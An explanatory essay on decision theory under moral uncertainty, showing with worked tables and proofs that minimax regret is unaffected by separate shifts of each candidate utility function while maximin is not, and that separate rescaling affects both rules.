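# How maximin and minimax regret respond when each candidate utility function is shifted and rescaled separately

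## What does a utility function leave undetermined, and how do the two rules use it?

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing under uncertainty without probabilities, and both judge an option by its worst case. Maximin picks the option whose lowest possible utility is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best the agent could have done is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case approach for agents who do not know the facts, and Leonard Savage proposed the regret version in 1951. The same rules apply, at least in principle, to an agent who knows the facts but is unsure how to value them.

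*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government considering a tax that would cut the use of oil and coal. Its members know that the tax would make people alive today worse off but benefit people in the future by slowing climate change. They do not know how to weigh the two groups' interests against each other, and no further fact about the tax would resolve this.

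An option is any act or plan the government could choose, and the menu is the set of options open to it. A value hypothesis is one candidate view of how good the options are. There are n hypotheses, any of which may be correct, and uᵢ(x) is the utility of option x under hypothesis i. If an option has chancy results with known odds, uᵢ(x) is its expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its possible results' utilities. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord mostly assume that the agent can also assign probabilities to the hypotheses, and they favour maximising expected value across hypotheses that are comparable. Worst-case rules are for an agent that has no such probabilities or does not trust the ones it has.

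### Two arbitrary numbers per hypothesis

A utility of 5 means nothing by itself. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the usual comparison with temperature. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The number doubles in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" on these scales depends only on the choice of scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both. If we add a third temperature, 30 degrees Celsius or 86 degrees Fahrenheit, the step from the lowest to the highest is twice the step from the lowest to the middle on either scale (20 against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). A scale whose zero and unit are both conventions is called an interval scale.

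Utility gets its interval scale from preferences between lotteries, by a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. For any two outcomes x and y, with x the better, we can arbitrarily assign 1 to x and 0 to y. These two values fix the utility of every other outcome z. If z lies between x and y, and is exactly as good as a lottery that gives x with probability 1/5 and y otherwise, z has utility 1/5. If z is better than x, and x is exactly as good as an even chance of y or z, z has utility 2. If z is worse than y, and y is exactly as good as an even chance of x or z, z has utility −1. The method requires that preferences rank every pair of lotteries without going round in circles, that no outcome is so good or bad that no odds can balance it, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not reverse their order.

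Could a quite different function represent the same preferences? It could not, and Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Let U and V both rank lotteries correctly by their expected utilities, and let z again lie between x and y. Some lottery that gives x with probability λ, and y otherwise, is exactly as good as z. Hence

U(z) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y) and V(z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y).

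The λ is the same in both equations because it comes from the preferences and not from either function. Solving the first equation for λ and putting the result into the second gives V(z) = aU(z) + b, where

a = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

The constant a is positive because both functions assign x a higher value than y, and neither a nor b depends on z. The same argument works when z is better than x or worse than y, using a lottery between z and whichever of x and y is further from it. Conversely, replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, leaves every ranking unchanged because it transforms every expected utility by the same formula.

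Multiplying a utility function by a positive number a changes its unit (a scaling), and adding b moves its zero point (a shift). Doing both is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit with a = 1.8 and b = 32. A utility function therefore contains two arbitrary numbers, so n value hypotheses contain 2n, with a positive aᵢ and a bᵢ of either sign for each.

The standard assumption is that each moral view measures options on an interval scale, where both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and this makes the count 2n. Some views might have less structure and only rank options, without any measure of how far apart they are. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, is sceptical of such views and gives an example with three options: give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999, or bomb a school. A ranking alone could not distinguish the trivial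 step from the first option to the second from the catastrophic step to the third. Other views might have more structure, with a natural zero, so that only the unit is arbitrary.

### Two rules for the worst case

For each option x, maximin finds the lowest of u₁(x), …, uₙ(x) and picks the option for which this lowest number is highest. Minimax regret needs one more step. The regret of x under hypothesis i is the utility of the best option on the menu under that hypothesis, minus the utility of x:

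rᵢ(x) = max uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x), with y ranging over the menu.

The rule then takes the largest of r₁(x), …, rₙ(x) for each option x and picks the option for which this number is smallest. An option's maximin score depends only on that option, while its regret also depends on the other options on the menu. *Maximin Safety* (2015) therefore writes the value of an act a as V(a) under maximin and as V(a, M) under minimax regret, where M is the menu.

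Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, preferred the word "loss" to "regret" because "regret" is charged with emotion and suggests that the agent will later find out what it missed. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, instead reads the rule psychologically, as the choice of someone who anticipates feeling regret, and so modifies it for agents who never learn the truth. Someone unsure between moral views may well never learn which was correct. Savage's reading suits that case better because it treats regret as the size of the mistake, whether or not anyone discovers it.

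Savage also had a reason for preferring the regret version, and it turns on a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit of utility in any event. Using the old one costs 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Now suppose that the owner can test the ladder for free and that the test errs one time in twenty, whatever the ladder's condition. (The error rate is an illustration and not Savage's.)

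| | Defective | Sound | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Follow the test | −1.45 | 0.90 | −1.45 | 0.45 |

Under maximin, the owner buys a new ladder however good the test is, as long as it sometimes errs on defective ladders. Under minimax regret, the owner follows the test. Savage called the maximin version "utterly untenable for statistics", where the purpose is to learn from observations. This argument concerns unknown facts and does not carry over directly to unknown values, for which there may be no test to run. Savage also had reservations about minimax regret, which he called "at best a rule of thumb".

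### Unknown facts and unknown values

In the ladder table, the columns are states of the world, and a single utility function determines the value in every cell. Bonanno gives a larger example of the same kind, with three actions, three states, and utility equal to the dollars received.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
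| Action 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Action 3 | 4 | 18 | 7 | 4 | 12 |

Maximin picks action 3 and minimax regret picks action 2. The utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, but neither choice depends on them. For example, if we double every number in the table and add 5, the lowest utilities become 9, 7 and 13, and the largest regrets become 40, 18 and 24, so both choices stay the same. In general, when one function covers all the columns, changing U to aU + b (with a > 0) turns each lowest utility m into am + b and multiplies every regret by a, so the actions keep their order under both rules.

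When the columns are value hypotheses, the table and formulas stay the same, but each column contains the values of a separate utility function with its own zero and unit. An 8 in one column need not represent the same amount of value as an 8 in the next. Changing all the columns by the same a and b still doesn't affect what either rule chooses, so the agent can take one hypothesis as the standard and measure the others against it. This fixes two of the 2n numbers. The other 2n − 2 are the zero and unit of each remaining hypothesis relative to the standard, and the hypotheses themselves don't determine them.

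In an example from the textbook chapter *Utilities*, Alice and Bob are choosing a book to read together. Each is indifferent between book B and a lottery with a 75% chance of their own favourite and a 25% chance of their least favourite. On a scale from 0 to 4, both therefore give B a utility of 3, but they might not enjoy it equally. Bob might be miserable reading even his favourite, and his 4 might represent the same enjoyment as Alice's 0. Carr reports that decision theorists generally regard such comparisons between people as meaningless, and that many philosophers think the same of comparisons between moral theories. If so, averaging utilities across theories would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. A worst-case rule would have the same problem, because picking the smaller of two utilities also requires comparing them.

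Whether the columns share a scale depends on where their numbers come from, and the column labels can mislead. Savage applied minimax regret to a group whose members disagree, using a jury as the model case, with one column for each person. But his jurors share one utility function and differ only in the probabilities they assign, so their columns are on a common scale, just as the states of the ladder are.

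Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, describe minimax regret as a common criterion for uncertainty about states that researchers had only recently proposed for imprecisely known utility. In an early example, *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier consider software that must decide for a user, such as a patient choosing a treatment. The software has the probability of every outcome under every decision, but only some bounds on the user's utilities. Wang and Boutilier let every candidate utility function run from 0 to 1 "for convenience", and their questions to the user take a known best and a known worst outcome as the fixed points. This treats the best outcome as equally good under all the candidates, and the worst as equally bad. That may be reasonable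 for one user, but it is still a substantive comparison between the candidates, and it sets all 2n numbers at once.

Carr favours a description that would remove the contrast between unknown values and unknown facts. On this description, the agent is unsure about one quantity, the genuine degree of moral value of each option, and the hypotheses are guesses at that quantity rather than theories with their own scales. The columns would then share a scale. The agent would still have to be able to say what it takes for an option to have the same genuine value under two of the guesses, so I don't think this approach provides the comparisons without further assumptions.

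### The running example

Consider an example with three options and two value hypotheses. Option A could be no carbon tax, B a moderate one and C a steep one. Hypothesis 1 could give more weight to people alive today, and hypothesis 2 more to people in the future.

| | Utility under hypothesis 1 | Utility under hypothesis 2 | Lowest utility | Regret under hypothesis 1 | Regret under hypothesis 2 | Largest regret |
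|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Maximin ranks each option by the smaller utility in its row, which is 1 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. B's is the highest, so maximin picks B.

Minimax regret first compares the options within each column. The best option under hypothesis 1 is A, with 10, and subtracting each utility from 10 gives regrets of 0, 4 and 8 for A, B and C. The best under hypothesis 2 is C, with 9, and the regrets are 8, 5 and 0. The largest regret is 8 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C, so minimax regret picks B as well. The two rules agree here only because of these particular numbers, and they pick different options in the table from Bonanno.

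The agent must choose one of these three options and cannot toss a coin between them. This restriction matters because a fair coin between A and C would have an expected utility of 6 under hypothesis 1 and 5 under hypothesis 2, matching B under one hypothesis and beating it under the other. Savage, following Wald, did allow such mixtures.

Both rules choose B by comparing numbers from different columns. Maximin puts B above C because 4 is more than 2, but the 4 is B's utility under hypothesis 2 and the 2 is C's utility under hypothesis 1. This is a level comparison, a claim that an option under one hypothesis is at least as good as some option under another. Minimax regret puts B above C because 5 is less than 8. The 5 is what the agent would gain under hypothesis 2 by having C instead of B, and the 8 is what it would gain under hypothesis 1 by having A instead of C. This is a unit comparison,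 a claim that a gain under one hypothesis is at least as large as some gain under another.

We can test whether a choice depends on such comparisons by rewriting the numbers in an equally valid way, with a new aᵢ and bᵢ for each hypothesis, and applying the rule again. A rule is invariant under a given kind of change if its choice stays the same on every menu. One menu on which the choice changes shows that the rule is not invariant, but proving invariance requires an argument that covers all menus. The old and new numbers represent each hypothesis equally well, so if the choice changes, it must have depended on a comparison between hypotheses that was implicit in the numbers.

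A defender of the rule can reply that the comparison is meaningful, so a rewriting that destroys it is not equally valid, and it is no flaw if the rule's choice then changes. The test cannot settle that dispute, but it does show that the two rules need different amounts of information. Shifting the utility functions separately can change what maximin picks but not what minimax regret picks, while rescaling them separately can change both.

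## What happens to each rule when the zero points move?

Suppose we shift every hypothesis by its own constant, so that uᵢ(x) becomes uᵢ(x) + bᵢ for every option x. The regret of x under hypothesis i becomes

max (uᵢ(y) + bᵢ) − (uᵢ(x) + bᵢ) = max uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x),

with y again ranging over the menu. The constant raises the best option and the chosen option by the same amount, so it cancels. Every regret on every menu stays the same, and so does the choice. Minimax regret is therefore invariant under shifts.

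Minimax regret is maximin with a particular choice of zero points. Let bᵢ = −max uᵢ(y), which gives the best option under each hypothesis a utility of 0. The shifted utility of x under hypothesis i is then uᵢ(x) − max uᵢ(y), which equals −rᵢ(x). The lowest shifted utility of x across the hypotheses is minus its largest regret, so maximin now picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the running example, this shift subtracts 10 from every utility under hypothesis 1 and 9 from every utility under hypothesis 2.

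| | Hypothesis 1, shifted | Hypothesis 2, shifted | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| B | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| C | −8 | 0 | −8 |

Maximin picks B from this table, as minimax regret did from the original one. If the best option has the same utility under every hypothesis, every utility function needs the same shift, so the two rules agree without separate shifts. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) gives this as the main special case in which the rules are equivalent, and notes that people sometimes confuse them.

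### How far the zero points can move maximin

Shifting one candidate utility function can change which option maximin picks, as the running example shows. The table gives each option's lowest utility before and after we add 10 to one of the functions.

| | Original numbers | 10 added to hypothesis 2 | 10 added to hypothesis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 9 |
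| Maximin picks | B | A | C |

Adding 10 to every utility under hypothesis 2 gives A, B and C utilities of 11, 14 and 19, all higher than any utility under hypothesis 1. Each option's lowest utility is then the one under hypothesis 1, so maximin picks A, the best option under that hypothesis. If the 10 is added to hypothesis 1 instead, maximin picks C, the best option under hypothesis 2. Minimax regret picks B with the original utilities and after either shift.

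Maximin's choice depends only on the difference between the two shifts. Let d be the amount we add to the utilities under hypothesis 2 minus the amount we add to those under hypothesis 1. Maximin picks C when d is below −2, B when d is between −2 and 5, and A when d is above 5. The shifts that turn maximin into minimax regret have d = −9 − (−10) = 1, so minimax regret picks B.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, discuss the same effect for unknown facts. They imagine a firm whose best possible payoff in a recession is lower than its worst possible payoff in a boom. Maximin then compares the firm's plans by their recession payoffs alone.

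If we can choose the zero points freely, maximin can select any option that no other option beats under every hypothesis. To prove this, let x be such an option and set bᵢ = −uᵢ(x). Then x has a utility of 0 under every hypothesis, and any other option y has a utility of uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x) under hypothesis i. Because y does not beat x under every hypothesis, at least one of these differences is zero or negative, so y's lowest utility is at most 0. Maximin therefore selects x, perhaps in a tie.

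Ties are rare. To tie with x, y must be at least as good as x under every hypothesis. If x is Pareto-optimal, no other option is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one, so y can tie only by being exactly as good as x under all of them.

The condition on x is also necessary. If some y beats x under every hypothesis, y still beats x after any shifts, so its lowest utility is always higher than x's. In the running example, an option with utilities of 5 and 3 would lose to B, which has 6 and 4, wherever we put the zero points. But A, B and C can each win with some choice of zero points, so maximin excludes none of them until something fixes those points.

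The shift in this proof matches a common way of measuring policies, which treats every option as a gain or a loss relative to x, where x could be the status quo. Suppose that the government has no carbon tax and gives that option, A, a utility of 0 under both hypotheses. B then has −4 and 3, C has −8 and 8, and maximin picks A. If the government already had the steep tax, C, and measured from there, A would have 8 and −8, B would have 4 and −5, and maximin would pick C. An agent that combines maximin with this way of measuring leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every hypothesis, so even a small loss under one hypothesis blocks a change.

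### Savage's distinction between loss and negative income

The difference between the two rules was easy to miss at first because of the kind of problem Wald was considering. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) traces Wald's rule to a 1939 paper. Wald used a "weight function" to express how serious each possible error was, and he proposed choosing the procedure with the smallest maximum risk (expected loss).

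Savage pointed out that "loss" could mean either regret or negative income, where an act's income in a given state is its expected utility there. He used the word only for regret. Wald always stated his rule as minimising the largest negative income, which is maximin. But in the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best available income is 0 in every state, so regret equals negative income. Savage believed that the regret version was Wald's idea until Wald disavowed it. In conversation, Wald described it as Savage's invention and was, in Savage's words, "tentatively sympathetic" to it.

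Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* contains several examples in which the best available income differs between states. These examples involve uncertainty about facts and use a single utility scale. Unlike the running example, they allow the agent to randomise.

In one of them, a person has three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The person must guess the denomination of the odd coin and pays 8 for a wrong guess. Before guessing, the person may look at one coin for a fee of 1. Whatever the person decides, they also pay a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny or receive a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. All amounts are in units of utility.

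| | Income if the odd coin is a penny | Income if the odd coin is a dime | Lowest income | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "penny" without looking | −10 | 12 | −10 | 8 |
| Guess by tossing a fair coin | −14 | 16 | −14 | 4 |
| Look at a random coin and guess the other denomination | −13⅔ | 16⅓ | −13⅔ | 3⅔ |

The tax and the bonus are shifts, so they don't affect regret, which is only the fee plus the expected penalty. Looking at a random coin and guessing the other denomination is wrong one time in three, so its regret is 1 + 8/3 = 3⅔ in every state.

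Savage averages each plan's regret over the six possible arrangements of the coins to prove that no plan's largest regret can be below 3⅔. The average regret is 4 for guessing without looking, 5 for looking and then ignoring what one sees, 6⅓ for guessing the denomination one sees, and 3⅔ for guessing the other one. Randomising between these plans cannot bring the average below 3⅔, and a plan's largest regret is never less than its average.

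Under maximin, the person guesses "penny" without looking. The lowest income under this plan is −10, the tax alone, while any other plan adds a fee or a chance of a penalty to the tax. If we swapped the tax and the bonus, the person would guess "dime" without looking. If we removed both, maximin would recommend looking, as minimax regret does. The person's guess therefore depends entirely on a payment that the guess cannot affect.

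The same happens in the ladder example, where the best available utility is −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound. To set both to 0, we add 1 to every utility in the defective state and subtract 1 from every utility in the sound state. The lowest utilities become −2 for buying, −9 for using the old ladder and −0.45 for following the test, so maximin now recommends the test.

These cases have a common explanation. Suppose an option has its lowest utility in a state where no available option does better. Every other option does at least as badly in that state, so none has a higher lowest utility. Free data cannot help, because even an agent who already knew the state could do no better in it. Minimax regret avoids this problem because the best option in each state has a regret of 0 there. The same problem could arise only if an option's largest regret were 0, and that option would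 then be best in every state.

A forecasting problem that Savage takes from Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, shows how much data maximin can waste. An agent has seen n tosses of a coin and does not know p, the coin's probability of heads. It must state a number q between 0 and 1 as its forecast for the next toss, and it pays (1 − q)² if the toss is heads and q² if it is tails. Its expected income is

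−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The forecast q appears only in the first term on the right. The second term is the loss due to the coin's randomness, which even an agent that knew p would incur. It varies with p, and the agent cannot change it, so it acts as a shift.

This cost is greatest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. A forecast of q = 1/2 gives an expected income of −1/4 whatever p is, and no forecast has a higher expected income when p = 1/2. Maximin therefore requires q = 1/2 after any number of tosses, even a million heads in a row.

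Regret drops the second term and leaves (q − p)², averaged over the data the agent might see. The constant forecast of 1/2 has a largest regret of 1/4, which occurs when the coin always lands the same way. The minimax-regret forecast starts from the observed share of heads and moves a fraction 1/(1 + √n) of the way towards 1/2. Its expected regret is

1 / (4(1 + √n)²)

for every p. With 100 tosses this is 1/484, so the largest regret of the maximin forecast is 121 times as great. An agent that has seen 60 heads in those 100 tosses would forecast about 0.59 under minimax regret and 0.5 under maximin.

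Manski reports a similar contrast for choosing between medical treatments. Under maximin, the choice does not depend on the data from a randomised trial. In common settings with balanced trials, minimax regret is close to the rule of choosing the treatment with the highest average outcome in the trial.

Savage did not think these examples settled the case for minimax regret. An agent estimating p could report the observed share of heads. With 100 tosses, the largest regret of this estimate is 0.0025, only slightly above the lowest achievable maximum of about 0.0021, and its regret is smaller than that of the minimax regret estimate whenever p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. Most people would prefer to report the observed share unless they had reason to think p was close to 1/2.

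*Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani 1992) constructs a case in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic in Savage's sense and maximin is not. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler 2015) describes this as a claim that minimax regret has the flaw Savage found in maximin, because an agent following minimax regret would never pay for some relevant experiments. Savage's argument from information therefore does not show that minimax regret always uses evidence well, but the proof of shift invariance does not depend on that argument.

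### Column linearity

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, column linearity, requires that adding a constant to every entry in one column never changes the choice. If each column is a value hypothesis, the choice must not change when one hypothesis's utility function is shifted by a constant. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) call the axiom "bonus invariance" and explain it as the idea that a bonus or penalty from Nature should not affect what one chooses.

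Minimax regret satisfies the axiom, but maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate it. The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest utility. If the highest gets a weight of 1/4 in the running example, the scores of A, B and C are 3.25, 4.5 and 3.75, and the rule picks B. Adding 10 to every utility under hypothesis 2 changes the scores to 10.25, 8 and 6.25, and the rule picks A. Laplace's rule, which adds up each row, satisfies the axiom because adding a constant to one column changes every total by the same amount.

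Why should anyone accept column linearity? Puppe and Schlag think that it has little intuitive appeal, and they follow the statistician Herman Chernoff in replacing it with an independence axiom about lotteries. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent's choice counts. On heads, the agent gets the option it chose from the menu. On tails, it gets a fixed outcome h whatever it chose. The axiom requires the agent to choose as it would have done without the coin. Under hypothesis i, choosing x now has an expected utility of

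½uᵢ(x) + ½uᵢ(h).

The coin halves every utility and then adds ½uᵢ(h). The halving affects all hypotheses alike, so it changes neither rule's choice, but the added term shifts each hypothesis separately. Suppose h has a utility of 0 under hypothesis 1 and 10 under hypothesis 2.

| | Hypothesis 1, with the coin | Hypothesis 2, with the coin | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
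| B | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 9.5 | 1 | 4 |

If the agent has to commit before the toss, maximin picks A. If it can wait and the coin lands heads, it faces the original menu and maximin picks B. Minimax regret picks B in both cases. Puppe and Schlag note that one can read the axiom as requiring consistency over time, since it should not matter whether the agent chooses before or after the toss. This reason for shift invariance doesn't assume that levels are incomparable, so it counts against maximin even when all the columns share a scale.

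An advocate of maximin can answer that the two situations differ. Before the toss, the possibility of h improves the agent's prospects under hypothesis 2, but after heads h is no longer possible. Maximin satisfies a weaker axiom, C-independence, which applies only when h is equally good in every column, so that the coin adds the same constant to each.

### Measuring from the worst option

Minimax regret is not the only worst-case rule that survives shifts. Instead of measuring down from the best option under each hypothesis, we can measure up from the worst. The gain of x under hypothesis i is

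uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ(y),

with y ranging over the menu, and the rule picks the option whose smallest gain is largest. A constant bᵢ cancels here just as it does in regret. Puppe and Schlag call this rule maximin joy, while *Maximin Safety* calls it by the name in its title. The latter paper motivates the rule with duck hunters who are running from a bear, each of whom only needs to stay ahead of the slowest.

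In the running example, the gains are 8 and 0 for A, 4 and 3 for B, and 0 and 8 for C, so maximin joy also picks B. The rules agree here by coincidence. *Maximin Safety* has a table of four acts and two states in which the three rules all pick different acts.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
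| Act 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Act 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Maximin picks act 4, minimax regret picks act 3 and maximin joy picks act 2. Shift invariance therefore does not single out one rule.

*Maximin Safety* writes all three rules as maximin applied to uᵢ(x) − tᵢ, where tᵢ is an anchor for column i. The anchor is 0 for maximin, the highest utility in the column for minimax regret, and the lowest for maximin joy. *Maximin Safety* also suggests using the column's average or median. A rule of this form is shift-invariant if adding bᵢ to the column also adds bᵢ to the anchor. The maximum, minimum, average and median all move with the column in this way, but a fixed anchor of 0 does not.

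All four moving anchors depend on which options are available, so adding a third option can change the ranking of the other two. This is familiar in decision theory for minimax regret, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes.

### Is a shift ever more than a convention?

When the columns are states of the world and share one utility scale, a shift can describe a real event. In the coin example, the person who has to pay the tax is worse off by 10, and someone who cares about how badly things could turn out may want to count that. Maximin counts it, while minimax regret counts only the part of the outcome that depends on the choice. For Manski, the conceptual appeal of minimax regret is that the largest regret measures how much utility the agent can lose through ignorance.

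One reason for counting the tax is compatible with minimax regret. People who have lost a lot of money usually need the next dollar more, so extra money adds more utility after the loss, and this is included when regret is calculated. Suppose that utility is the square root of wealth, and that a tax reduces someone's wealth from 100 to 36. An extra 13 would now raise their utility by 1, from 6 to 7, compared with about 0.63 without the tax. A tax in money is therefore not a shift in utility, and it can change the choice under minimax regret. Savage's tax is in units of utility, so the numbers already include greater need.

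A defender of maximin must then hold that, of two equal gains in utility, the one in the worse state matters more. This view is coherent when the levels are comparable, but it does not by itself lead to maximin. An agent could give extra weight to worse states without giving them absolute priority, as maximin does. In an example from Puppe and Schlag, one act gives 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and another gives 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second act, and would still do so if the 20 were 20 million.

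When the utility functions represent value hypotheses, adding 10 to every utility under hypothesis 2 may just restate the same moral view, rather than describe an event that happens to anyone. The shift changes the view only if utility levels are comparable between hypotheses, and defenders of maximin then have to accept its consequences. Suppose that hypothesis 2 includes a vast amount of suffering that hypothesis 1 leaves out, and that no carbon tax would affect it. If this lowers every utility under hypothesis 2 by 1,000, maximin picks C, the best option under that hypothesis. It would pick C even if C's advantage under hypothesis 2 were only 0.01 and its disadvantage under hypothesis 1 were still 8.

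The defender can say that the world is far worse if hypothesis 2 is correct, and that an improvement matters most there. The critic can say that the suffering is the same whichever option the government picks, so it should not affect the choice. Both assume that utility levels can be meaningfully compared between the hypotheses. If they can't, the 1,000 is only a convention, and maximin's choice depends on it.

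## What happens to each rule when the units change?

Minimax regret ignores zero points, but it depends on units, and so does maximin. Suppose we multiply every utility under hypothesis i by a positive factor aᵢ. The regret of x under that hypothesis becomes

max aᵢuᵢ(y) − aᵢuᵢ(x) = aᵢ(max uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)) = aᵢrᵢ(x),

with y ranging over the menu. The factor multiplies every regret under hypothesis i, so it works as a weight on that hypothesis. A common factor for all hypotheses changes nothing, so only the ratios between the factors matter. A factor above 1 corresponds to a smaller unit, as when we rewrite a price in euros as a price in cents.

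In the running example, we can leave hypothesis 1 alone and multiply the utilities under hypothesis 2 by 0.1 or by 10.

| | Hypothesis 2 × 0.1 | Original numbers | Hypothesis 2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret of A, B, C | 0.8, 4, 8 | 8, 5, 8 | 80, 50, 8 |
| Minimax regret picks | A | B | C |
| Lowest utility of A, B, C | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 1, 4, 2 | 10, 6, 2 |
| Maximin picks | C | B | A |

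Multiplying the utilities under hypothesis 2 by 10 moves minimax regret from B to C, the best option under that hypothesis, and moves maximin from B to A, the worst. Multiplying them by 0.1 instead moves minimax regret to A and maximin to C. For a factor of s, minimax regret picks A when s is below 0.5, B between 0.5 and 1.6, and C above 1.6. Maximin picks C when s is below 0.5, B between 0.5 and 6, and A above 6.

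### Why the two rules move in opposite directions

Under minimax regret, raising aᵢ can only move the choice, apart from ties, to an option with the same or a lower regret under hypothesis i. Suppose that x has a smaller largest regret than y, and also a smaller regret under hypothesis i. If x's largest regret doesn't change when aᵢ rises, it is still smaller than y's, because raising a factor never lowers a regret. If x's largest regret does change, it becomes aᵢrᵢ(x), which is less than aᵢrᵢ(y) and therefore less than y's largest regret. In both cases x still has the smaller largest regret, so the choice can't move from x to y.

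Under maximin, scaling up a utility function has no consistent effect on a hypothesis's influence, because it stretches each utility's distance from zero, and the zero is arbitrary. If the utilities under hypothesis 2 are all positive, multiplying them by 10 raises them, so they are less likely to be the lowest in their rows and the hypothesis has less influence on the choice. The same factor lowers the utilities if they are all negative, which gives the hypothesis more influence.

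In the running example, maximin still picks B if we lower every utility by 5 or by 10, but a change of unit then affects it differently in each case.

| | Hypothesis 2 × 0.1 | No scaling | Hypothesis 2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, original table | C | B | A |
| Maximin, table lowered by 5 | B | B | C |
| Maximin, table lowered by 10 | A | B | C |
| Minimax regret, any of the three | A | B | C |

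If we subtract 10 from every utility in the table, none is positive, and maximin moves in the same direction as minimax regret. If we subtract 5 instead, A has utilities of 5 and −4 while B has 1 and −1. Each option's lowest utility is then the one under hypothesis 2, and multiplying −4 and −1 by the same positive factor can't make A's the higher of the two, so maximin never chooses A. An agent that uses maximin therefore can't tell what a change of unit will do until it has set the zero points.

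### Which options can minimax regret select?

If nothing fixes the units, how much does minimax regret rule out? On a finite menu, it rules out only the options that are not Pareto-optimal. Let x be a Pareto-optimal option. If x has no regret under any hypothesis, the rule picks it whatever the factors are. Otherwise, set

aᵢ = 1/rᵢ(x)

for every hypothesis under which x has some regret. This makes each of those regrets equal to 1. Under the remaining hypotheses, x is a best option and its regret is 0. There, choose aᵢ so large that every option with any regret at all has a scaled regret above 1. This is possible because a finite menu has a smallest positive regret under each hypothesis.

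The largest regret of x is now 1. Another option y does as well only if its regret is no greater than x's under every hypothesis in the first group and 0 under every hypothesis in the second. Such a y is at least as good as x under every hypothesis. Since x is Pareto-optimal, y cannot be better under any of them, so the two are equally good under all of them. Minimax regret therefore picks x, and only an equivalent option can tie with it.

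In the running example, minimax regret chooses B if we multiply the utilities on hypothesis 1 by 1/4 and those on hypothesis 2 by 1/5. The largest regrets are then 1.6 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. It chooses C if the factor is 1/8 on hypothesis 1 and anything above 1/5 on hypothesis 2. Without a comparison of units, we can therefore infer little more from a single choice by minimax regret than that the chosen option is Pareto-optimal. Shifting each utility function freely had much the same effect on maximin.

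Maximising a weighted sum of utilities is more restrictive. With positive weights p and q on the two hypotheses, B does at least as well as A only if 3q ≥ 4p, and at least as well as C only if 4p ≥ 5q. These conditions cannot both hold, so an agent that maximises expected value across the hypotheses will never choose B, whatever probabilities and units it uses. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that, more generally, weighted sums usually miss some Pareto-optimal points that other ways of combining the objectives can reach.

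Engineers and operations researchers know the free-scaling result in another form. They plot each option as a point, with one axis per objective, and mark an ideal point with the best available value on every axis. An option's weighted Chebyshev distance from the ideal point is its largest weighted shortfall on any axis. If the objectives are candidate utility functions, this distance is the option's largest regret after scaling by the weights.

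*Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) credits the method to a 1976 paper by Bowman and states the matching theorem. When distance is measured from a point slightly better than the ideal one, an option minimises that distance for some positive weights if and only if no other option beats it on every objective.

The slightly better reference point matters when the menu is infinite. Suppose each number t from 0 to 1 is an option with regret t² under hypothesis 1 and 1 − t under hypothesis 2. Only t = 0 has zero regret under hypothesis 1, so it is Pareto-optimal. Its largest scaled regret is a₂. But for a small enough positive t, the scaled regrets a₁t² and a₂(1 − t) are both below a₂, so minimax regret never picks t = 0. Measuring from the slightly better point makes every distance positive, including that of t = 0 under hypothesis 1, so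 a large enough weight on that hypothesis selects t = 0.

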